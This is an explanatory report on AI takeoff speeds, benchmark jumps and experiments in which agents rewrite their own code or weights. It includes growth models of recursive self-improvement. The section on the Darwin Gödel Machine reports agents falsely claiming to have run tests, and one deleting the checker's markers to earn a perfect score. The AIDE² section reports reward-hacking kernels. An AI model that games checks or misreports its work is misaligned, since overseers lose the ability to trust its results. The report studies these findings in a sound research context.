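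Averaging hides such leaps when they come at different times. A 40-point leap on one of 134 tasks moves the average by only 0.3 points. ByteDance found that the curve's fitting error kept falling as the team averaged over more tasks. But if one change lifted a quarter of the tasks by 40 points at once, the average would jump by 10 points. A smooth average is therefore evidence that nothing has recently lifted many tasks together, but the next discovery could still do so.

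The right curve for a forecast depends on its purpose. A company buying computing power for varied work needs the average across tasks. Someone who wants to know when agents will be able to run a laboratory procedure unaided needs the curve for that task, because the average is a poor guide to the date. For self-improvement, the curve for a single task may matter more, because one weak skill, such as choosing experiments, could hold back the loop even if its other skills improve smoothly.

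### The dispute over takeoff speed

Long before these benchmarks existed, researchers argued about whether AI as a whole would arrive abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued for abruptness in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet only humans build spacecraft. On this view, a fairly small improvement in a mind's design can make it vastly more capable. Yudkowsky also expected AI to speed up its own improvement, which would make the rise in capability even steeper.

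Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied to this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems. He thought someone would probably build a slightly worse system before anyone built an extremely capable one. He also argued that new ideas usually work badly at first and become valuable through refinement.

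Christiano turned this into a testable definition. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, since such growth would be far faster than any in history. He expected AI to transform the economy earlier than believers in a sudden takeoff expected, because the weaker systems that come first would already be valuable.

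The history of reasoning models partly supports both sides. Weak versions came first, as Christiano expects, but the main rise on ARC-AGI-1 took only a few months.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also recorded forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. By those odds, the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. It shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it came in a jump.

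### Jumps in past technologies

For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt progress in 37 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten jumps, backed by reasonably solid data, that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

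These numbers can't be used as a base rate, because the group deliberately searched for trends that might contain jumps. But they show that large jumps happen, and the ten cases had quite different causes. The first nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy, and their gain in explosive power per kilogram equalled thousands of years of earlier progress. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts at a much higher temperature than any known before.

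The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was much larger than earlier ships mainly because its backers paid for the extra size. It lost money, and about 40 years passed before anyone built a longer ship. Such a jump doesn't mean the underlying rate of progress has changed, and an unusually large training run could produce the same pattern in AI.

### ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to over 70%

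In ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, a model sees the game and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. When the benchmark came out, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Some weeks later, ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* recorded 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, so there was no visible progress at first. The table gives later scores, and its last column shows results when models could also use their developers' own tools for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations.

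| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With developer's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

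The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores in the last column. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) gives ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the standard score for Fable 5.2.

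The scoring formula makes the rise steeper than the underlying progress. A model's score on each level is the square of its efficiency relative to people, so taking twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and taking five times as many scores 4%. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total.

A hypothetical model can finish only the first level of each game, and it uses three times as many actions as a person. Each new version finishes one more level and lowers that ratio by 0.5.

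| Version | Levels finished | Actions compared with a person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 times | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 times | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 times | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 times | 30% |
| 5 | 5 | Equal | 100% |

Progress in equal steps therefore roughly triples the score each time. A model that solved the first level of every game might still score under 1%, so a score that low could hide real ability.

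The scoring formula doesn't fully explain the jump, though. If scores followed a single S-curve, the odds (points won divided by points missed) would grow by the same factor each month. On the standard setup, the best model's odds grew by a factor of about 1.6 a month from March to June, nearly 7 a month from then until late July, and 1.8 a month after that. The imaginary model's odds grow by roughly the same factor from version to version up to a score of 30%, so the scoring alone would not create a burst in the middle.

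Part of that burst may have come earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Fable-class models scored around 20%, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, eight days after Opus 4.8's result of 1.5%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a coding test, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8. Mercor, which runs the test, had never recorded a larger gap between consecutive frontier releases. A similar gain on such a different test suggests that a more general ability had improved, not just skill at puzzle games.

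The way the games work may also have helped concentrate the gains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "binary-like pattern" in which, once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it plays about as efficiently as a person. Its score on that game then rises from low to high, and if one improvement in working out rules has this effect on many games at once, the average jumps too. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", though Astra's score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. The testers had time to run Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, so the gaps between models are hard to measure precisely.

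Targeted training could also explain some of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which a model trains on possibly millions of puzzles that it generates itself. The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by design or by accident. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt never mentioned it. To make such training harder, the foundation has kept most of the new games private and made them different from the public ones. If developers ran such a loop on similar games anyway, the rise would be an impressive result for self-improvement on one kind of task, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

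Chollet had expected a frontier model to master the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. Hacker News user mvkel quotes him as saying it happened about twice as fast. The speed was a surprise, but his estimate was off by only about a factor of two, much less than the leap from 1.5% to 62.7% in three months seems to imply.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

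Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd compares two versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months. On the version published by the research group Epoch AI, outside estimates place it roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. A commenter on his post disagrees, saying that both charts use Anthropic's data and that one was converted to Epoch's scale. If so, the difference between the charts may come more from the conversion than from what the model can do.

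Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends heavily on where the new trend begins. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6. A single unusual model at the end of the trend line can produce either number.

Todd considers four explanations. The first is that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up after falling behind. The second is that the company made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward without raising the long-run rate. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests it is about five times larger. The third is that AI learned general skills in planning and correcting errors, in which case the gains will continue. The fourth is that AI tools made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. Todd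 finds the first two the most plausible and thinks the estimated productivity gains are too small to support the fourth. Anthropic also says it traced the gains it could identify to human research, but it hasn't published the details.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, as expected if the jump came from Mythos Preview's larger size. Todd had proposed watching METR's measurements of task length, but METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of 16 hours or more. He also suggested checking whether the next releases were ahead of trend. Two months later, Fable 5 was well ahead on Mercor's test, which suggests the jump wasn't a fluke. A larger training run could still explain it, because later models could be just as large. The evidence favours a real gain in coding and agent work, but it is too limited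 to show a lasting change in the rate of progress.

### Data that could separate a jump from a fast rise

The most useful missing data are models' test scores during training. The public sees a new model every few weeks or months, so a smooth rise in ability between two releases looks like a sudden jump. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and testing those copies would show whether an ability appeared gradually or during a small part of training.

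Researchers would also need to know how much computing power went into each model. If Mythos Preview used five times as much as its predecessor and its score matched what the earlier relation between compute and performance predicts, it was a jump over time but not relative to input, like the *Great Eastern*. A score well above the prediction would suggest a better method.

To keep results comparable, every model should face the same tasks with the same harness and amount of reasoning, since those choices raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. Partial credit would reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score hides, and harder tasks would leave room for scores to rise. Publishing results for each task would show whether scores on many tasks rose together, as they would after a broad discovery.

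Finally, a single gap between a model's score and the trend line is meaningful only if it is large compared with the usual scatter. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so six months of progress in two months puts Mythos Preview roughly five points above the line. That would be remarkable if earlier models had stayed within one point of the line, but not if they had often missed it by four. The next few models show whether the change was a one-off jump, after which scores rise at the old rate from the new level, or an acceleration, in which case the gap between their scores and the old trend keeps growing.

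## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

The harness around a language model is ordinary software, so a coding agent can edit it like any other program. Several groups have built self-improvement loops this way, and most of the loops follow the same steps:

1. Score a working agent on a set of tasks.
2. Give its code and a record of its failures to an improver, which proposes a change.
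3. Run the changed agent on the tasks.
4. Keep the new version if it scores better, then repeat.

The model's weights usually stay fixed. A change to the agent's code might add a better tool for editing files, or have the agent write three solutions and pick one. If the agent also writes these changes itself, getting better at coding could help it make a better change next time, and the loop would be recursive.

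### From a single line to a family tree

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison had the best agent so far write the next version. The agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

Always building on the current best version can stall progress, because a large gain sometimes requires a change that lowers the score at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore keeps an archive of earlier versions. It picks the parent of each new version partly at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. Its score on SWE-bench rose from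 20% to 50%.

The same experiments produced reward hacking. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the checker used to detect false claims.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, instead favours parent agents whose descendants have done well, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants become. This matters for recursion because an agent that is good at coding tasks isn't necessarily good at improving coding agents.

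### Letting agents edit the improver

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change one part of it, the hand-written step that turned test results into instructions for what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the improver in one program, all of which the improver can rewrite. People still set the rules for scoring agents and choosing which ones to build on. During the runs, the improver added a log of past scores and a memory for lessons. One entry recorded that an agent had reviewed papers too harshly, and another that a later correction had made the reviews too lenient.

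The editable improver brought no advantage in coding. The new system's score on the Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The difference was larger outside coding. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the new system's typical run went from 0% to 71%, but with a fixed improver it typically stayed at 0%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after the researchers adapted it to the task by hand, and an existing AI reviewer scored 63%. The rise from 0% overstates the improvement, because the first agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format, and a coin flip in the right format would score about 50%.

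Zhang and colleagues then took improvers that had evolved on paper reviews and robot training and had them build a grader for Olympiad mathematics solutions. Starting from the same simple agent, the original improver typically produced a grader that still scored 0% after 50 rounds, while the evolved improvers' graders reached 62%. The original improver reached only 10% when given the evolved task agent, so most of the benefit came from the improver. This is direct evidence that an improver got better and that the gain carried over to another field.

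But the original improver was a weak baseline, since it usually failed to get past the formatting problem. When the team let the original system keep editing itself for 200 rounds, it reached 61%. Systems that began with an evolved improver reached 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved improver therefore gave systems a head start but didn't clearly raise their final score. Starting from a strong human-built grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

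### Eight days of changes to an AI research agent

AIDE² applies the same idea to an agent that does AI research tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which builds such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as making a model more accurate. It writes one candidate after another and sees a public score for each. After spending a fixed budget on model calls and computing, it submits one candidate. In the outer loop, an improver reads the code and grades of earlier agents and rewrites the best agent. AIDE² runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, optimisation puzzles and harness design. It grades the submissions on hidden data and keeps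 the new version only if the average grade rises.

The fixed budget means an agent can't raise its grade simply by spending more. The hidden data also changed which rewrites AIDE² kept. About a quarter of the working rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best on the public scores but not on the hidden ones.

In eight days, the improver proposed 99 changes and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four changes.

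The original agent always refined its best candidate and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent spread its effort over five strategies, and every five steps it tried a different one on its best candidate. It also read a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the four outside benchmarks, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

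The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many changes would be accepted if no proposal were better than the starting agent but every score contained some independent noise. A proposal is accepted whenever its score happens to beat the best so far, so 99 useless proposals produce about 4.2 acceptances on average. Three such runs would average about 12.6 in total, and AIDE²'s three runs had 13. The close match is partly a coincidence, since real errors aren't fully independent and some of AIDE²'s proposals crashed without receiving a grade. Even so, the case for AIDE² has to rest on tests that weren't used to choose the changes.

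Srikanth and colleagues ran four such tests. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses data-science competitions, and FML-Bench uses tasks in research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a physics-based weather-forecasting program. Higher scores are better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
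| After step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Final (step 85) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four, so luck in selection can't explain the whole gain. Its lead over the human-built agent is less certain. The two are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about as large as the statistical error. The final agent clearly leads on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent scored slightly below the original there, so it wasn't a strong baseline.

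Weather forecasting is the most interesting case because the tasks that guided the loop included nothing like it. Each agent had three attempts. The two evolved agents found the same kind of numerical change every time, while the other two found a comparable solution at most once. The loop seems to have made the agent more reliable at finding a solution that was already within reach. This transfer is useful, although the new task still had an exact score.

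The evolved agents also did less reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues had each agent speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on AI chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, and the team then tested the kernels in real training runs. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in real training. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 cases) for the final one, compared with 39% (15 cases) for the human-built agent. The measure also includes honest mistakes, because a kernel can fail in this way even if the agent never tried to exploit the test.

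The drop may come partly from a reminder in the final agent's prompts that the score will depend on hidden data, but the team didn't test which change caused it. Another change fixed a fault in one task's hidden scoring script, which scored none of the test cases if one failed. The fix seems legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's grade without improving the agent's research ability. It also shows that an agent's code could affect the grader even though the agent never saw the hidden data.

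Throughout the eight-day run, Weco's human-built agent proposed the changes to a separate agent. Despite the paper's title, the run was therefore a self-improvement loop with a fixed improver. To test for recursion, the team used the agent from step 47 as the improver in three runs and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs started from the same agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built one.

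The evolved improver got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. That could be a real gain in speed, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because grades vary a lot between runs and more runs would cost too much. In *Hyperagents*, the evolved improver easily outperformed one that could hardly improve anything. Together, the two experiments suggest that a loop can make a poor improver competent, but neither shows that it can make a strong one better.

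### Five claims and the evidence for them

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They distinguish five claims such studies can make and count how often the studies report the right test for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Scores on held-out tasks | 54 of 90 |
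| Gains accumulate | Independent scores at several points in the run | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full runs, each with an independent test | 20 of 90 |
| The improver gets better | A swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| Gains compound | Repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows | Not counted |

Sixty percent of the studies used held-out tasks, and 22% audited two or more reruns. The true shares may be lower, because a language model did much of the first reading and the figures were 45% and 14% in a random sample that people checked. The count covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, and a missing test doesn't mean that a system failed.

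A self-improvement loop can produce a better system yet nearly stop making progress on anything except its own data. In one study, a system for reading heart traces cut its error rate on its own feedback data from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

The claim that the improver has got better is the hardest of these to test, because the system and its improver usually change together. If a loop gains ten points in its first round and five in its fifth, the improver may have got worse, or it may have got better while the remaining problems got harder. A swap test settles the question because the improvers from both rounds work on the same system with the same budget. Adding more rounds of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

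The two starting systems must be identical, and equal scores aren't enough. For example, two agents may both score zero, one because it can't do the task and the other because it prints correct answers in the wrong format. Almost any improver will raise the second agent's score more.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a comparison involving it, and 22 of those comparisons favour the new method. Only four use identical starting systems and matched budgets. Seven others compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. These comparisons show whether an editable improver helps, but they don't isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs soon reach different systems.

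The four matched comparisons gave mixed results. In the oldest, on a system called STOP, the self-improved improver helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Another system, MASS, improved according to AI judges but stayed flat on two benchmarks that programs could check. The comparison on MetaRSI-v1, described earlier, favoured the revised improver. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the paper that introduced that system, also surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% choose changes by a score that a machine can check. Even the best of this evidence therefore comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

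*Hyperagents* did not meet Chen and colleagues' standard in October because its transfer experiment moved the improver and the task agent together. The November version separates them and comes much closer to a proper swap test. It gives both improvers the same number of rounds, but not necessarily the same amount of compute.

### How much of a gain survives outside the loop

Scores can rise a lot on the tasks that guide a self-improvement loop but barely change on other tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a harness that scored 92.8 on the tasks that guided its loop, the highest score in its study, but stayed within a point of the original harness on other tasks. In another study, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on 60 coding tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% and gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the comparison system, lost 3.4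 points on one of those two benchmarks.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) tested this more systematically. In 180 runs, five AI models tried to improve harnesses for four kinds of task. Each model could study its results on development tasks and see its overall score on validation tasks, but a third set of tasks stayed hidden until the model had submitted its final harness. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the score on the hidden tasks was lower than the best validation score. Some of those validation scores were probably lucky, though the hidden tasks may also have been harder.

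Most harnesses still beat the version they started from, but the gains depended heavily on how good that version was. Ursekar and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement:

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A harness whose score rises from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, because it has covered half the distance to 100%. The table shows averages for two of the benchmarks, GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

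| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0% | 0.310 |
| GAIA | OpenCode, an existing agent | 47.5% | 0.163 |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6% | 0.023 |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0% | 0.309 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 0.132 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 |

The formula already adjusts for a strong harness having less room to improve, so that can't explain the decline. The easy fixes seem to run out first. A reported gain from a deliberately simple starting agent is therefore weak evidence of how much a loop would improve a product that people have already refined. This objection partly applies to AIDE², because Weco made the starting version by stripping down an older agent.

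Harnesses are also partly specific to the model they were built for. When Ursekar and colleagues ran the finished harnesses with two other models, only part of the gain remained on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was GAIA, where any working harness beats the stub. Weco reports a similar pattern. With the strong model Fable 5, the evolved agent's advantage on MLE-Bench was within statistical error, but on ALE-Bench it remained clear with all three models the team tried.

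Some gains come from making more attempts. In one HarnessOpt-Bench run, the last three changes had the agent try each question four, then five, then six times. AIDE²'s fixed budget limits this kind of gain, since extra attempts at one step leave less money for other steps.

A better harness may also bring out an ability the model already has, instead of adding a new one. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared a 20-billion-parameter model in an optimised harness with a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family on legal questions. With one attempt per question, the small model was 16 points ahead. With 11 attempts, the large model had overtaken it, and with 64 attempts, the large model could solve 60% of the questions and the small model 56%. The harness had made the small model more consistent, but had not enabled it to solve as many of the questions as the large model could.

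One result in *HarnessOpt-Bench* is more favourable to continued progress. Over eight months of releases, newer Claude and GPT models got steadily better at improving the same starting harnesses. This is close to a swap test between generations, although the models had no limit on computing. The improvement comes from companies training new models, not from a harness rewriting itself, but a loop that uses the latest model as its improver would still benefit.

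### The cost of checking changes

Proposing a change to a harness takes little compute because the improver only has to write some code, but testing whether the change helps means running the new agent on many tasks. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this compute in tokens for several methods on 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks, using two models. For three methods that test their changes before adopting them, testing took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tokens used for improvement. All three used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves.

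The researchers compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the agent reviews its failures and revises a short note, which it reads before later tasks. The note is not tested before the agent uses it. In every setting, this method was at least as accurate as the other three, and it used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Compared with no learning, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points while using 3.6% more tokens.

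On the command-line tasks with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a method called Meta-Harness solved 77.5% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for the notes, a difference of one task. Its improved harness used 184 million tokens for the work itself, compared with 214 million with the notes, but finding that harness took another 578 million. At the same saving per task, Meta-Harness would have to work through about 1,700 tasks without further searching to save as many tokens as the search used. A company with millions of similar tasks might find that worthwhile, so these short sequences of tasks are a hard test for methods that use many tokens on searching. Each comparison also rests on a single run.

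Checking whether a change helped takes many attempts because small gains are hard to tell from luck. If an agent succeeds about half the time, each version needs roughly 200 independent attempts to distinguish a 10-point gain from chance (at two standard errors). A 2-point gain needs about 5,000, because halving the size of the gain quadruples the number of attempts. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but each new improvement still takes more attempts to confirm as the loop uses up the easy ones. A loop that checks less to save money will accept more changes that only looked better by luck.

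### Models that edit their own weights

An agent can also try to change the model inside the harness. Developers normally change a model by training it, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), models edited their weights directly. A model with 27 billion parameters received some mathematics problems, its graded answers and a tool for reading and changing its weights. It could run itself to test an edit but could not use training. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on problems the model had not seen.

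In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. The best of the three submitted edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. That edit made the same small change to a setting in many of the model's layers. The original model often repeated itself until it reached the limit on answer length, and the edited one did so less often. Much of the gain may come from finishing answers rather than from better mathematical reasoning, and a longer limit might also have let the model finish more answers.

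The model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote a small part of the copy with very large random values, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The model found the damaged part and limited the extreme values, which brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. Smaller models under the same rules either made no edit or broke themselves.

However, every session started from the original weights, so each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it, and the edited model never made the next edit. The rising scores over eight sessions therefore came from repeated search by one fixed improver, not from recursive self-improvement.

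Two other projects do close that loop. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes a program that changes its own weights, and whether the change is kept depends on the model's results on a hidden set of problems. The edited model then writes the next program. *Self-WSP* (2026) does something similar with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters. Its best runs more than quadrupled the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

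*Self-WSP* also includes the kind of control that Chen and colleagues recommend, a search that makes random edits and keeps the best. Random edits did as well as the model's own on grade-school mathematics but worse on MATH500. So the model's choices helped on the harder problems, but trial and selection could account for the gain on the easier ones. When the researchers let the edited models continue, the best runs improved further, but typical runs improved little more.

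## When improvement would speed itself up

In most of the experiments so far, people or a fixed program proposed the changes, so a gain in one round didn't make the next round faster. If AI did the research that improves AI, each gain could speed up the search for the next one. But later gains would be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones early.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this contest with a computer that runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if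 each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and progress keeps speeding up. Progress stays at a constant pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### The condition in numbers

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. Let r be the number of times A doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. One more doubling of A then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the software doing the work is now twice as good, so the time needed changes by a factor of

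2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1 this equals 1, and the doublings come at a steady pace. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reaches the same threshold from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

E is research effort per month, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and θ is a constant. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore increases with A only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1.

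The table assumes no duplication and a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 321 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 32 |

In the first year the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, because errors in measuring software progress are far larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2.2 doublings. At r = 1.3, growth is clearly faster in the second year than in the first, but it looks like a jump only in the third year, when A grows more than 250-fold. So r > 1 means acceleration, and someone who measured A carefully would notice it a year or more before it looked sudden.

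Taken literally, the r = 1.3 row reaches infinity in month 41, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. Eth and Davidson expect it to reach zero at the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a person reaches adulthood after roughly 10²⁴ brain operations, about a hundredth of the number of operations used in the largest AI training runs in early 2025.

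Duplication makes the curves less extreme. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.3, ten doublings take 43 months instead of 32. A loop with r below 1 can still improve quickly for a while. If the first doubling took one month, r = 0.7 would give about five doublings, or a 30-fold gain, in the first year.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. It compares this to the first nuclear reactor, where the key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, just above 1 it grows steadily, and far above 1 it explodes. The thresholds for k and r differ slightly, because a reactor grows exponentially at a constant k above 1, whereas software does so at r = 1.

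The reactor also shows why delays matter. Its k was 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons came late. If all of them had come immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model of AI development, along with the share of each gain that survives the development process. A better training method speeds up research only after someone has used it to train a new AI model, tested that model and put it to use.

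### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a kind of software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI has its best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. It measures effort by the number of tests, and improvement by the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in playing strength. This gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

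For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) did the same for language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) based its figure on image recognition. The table also includes the newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

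| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Epoch AI | Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
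| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

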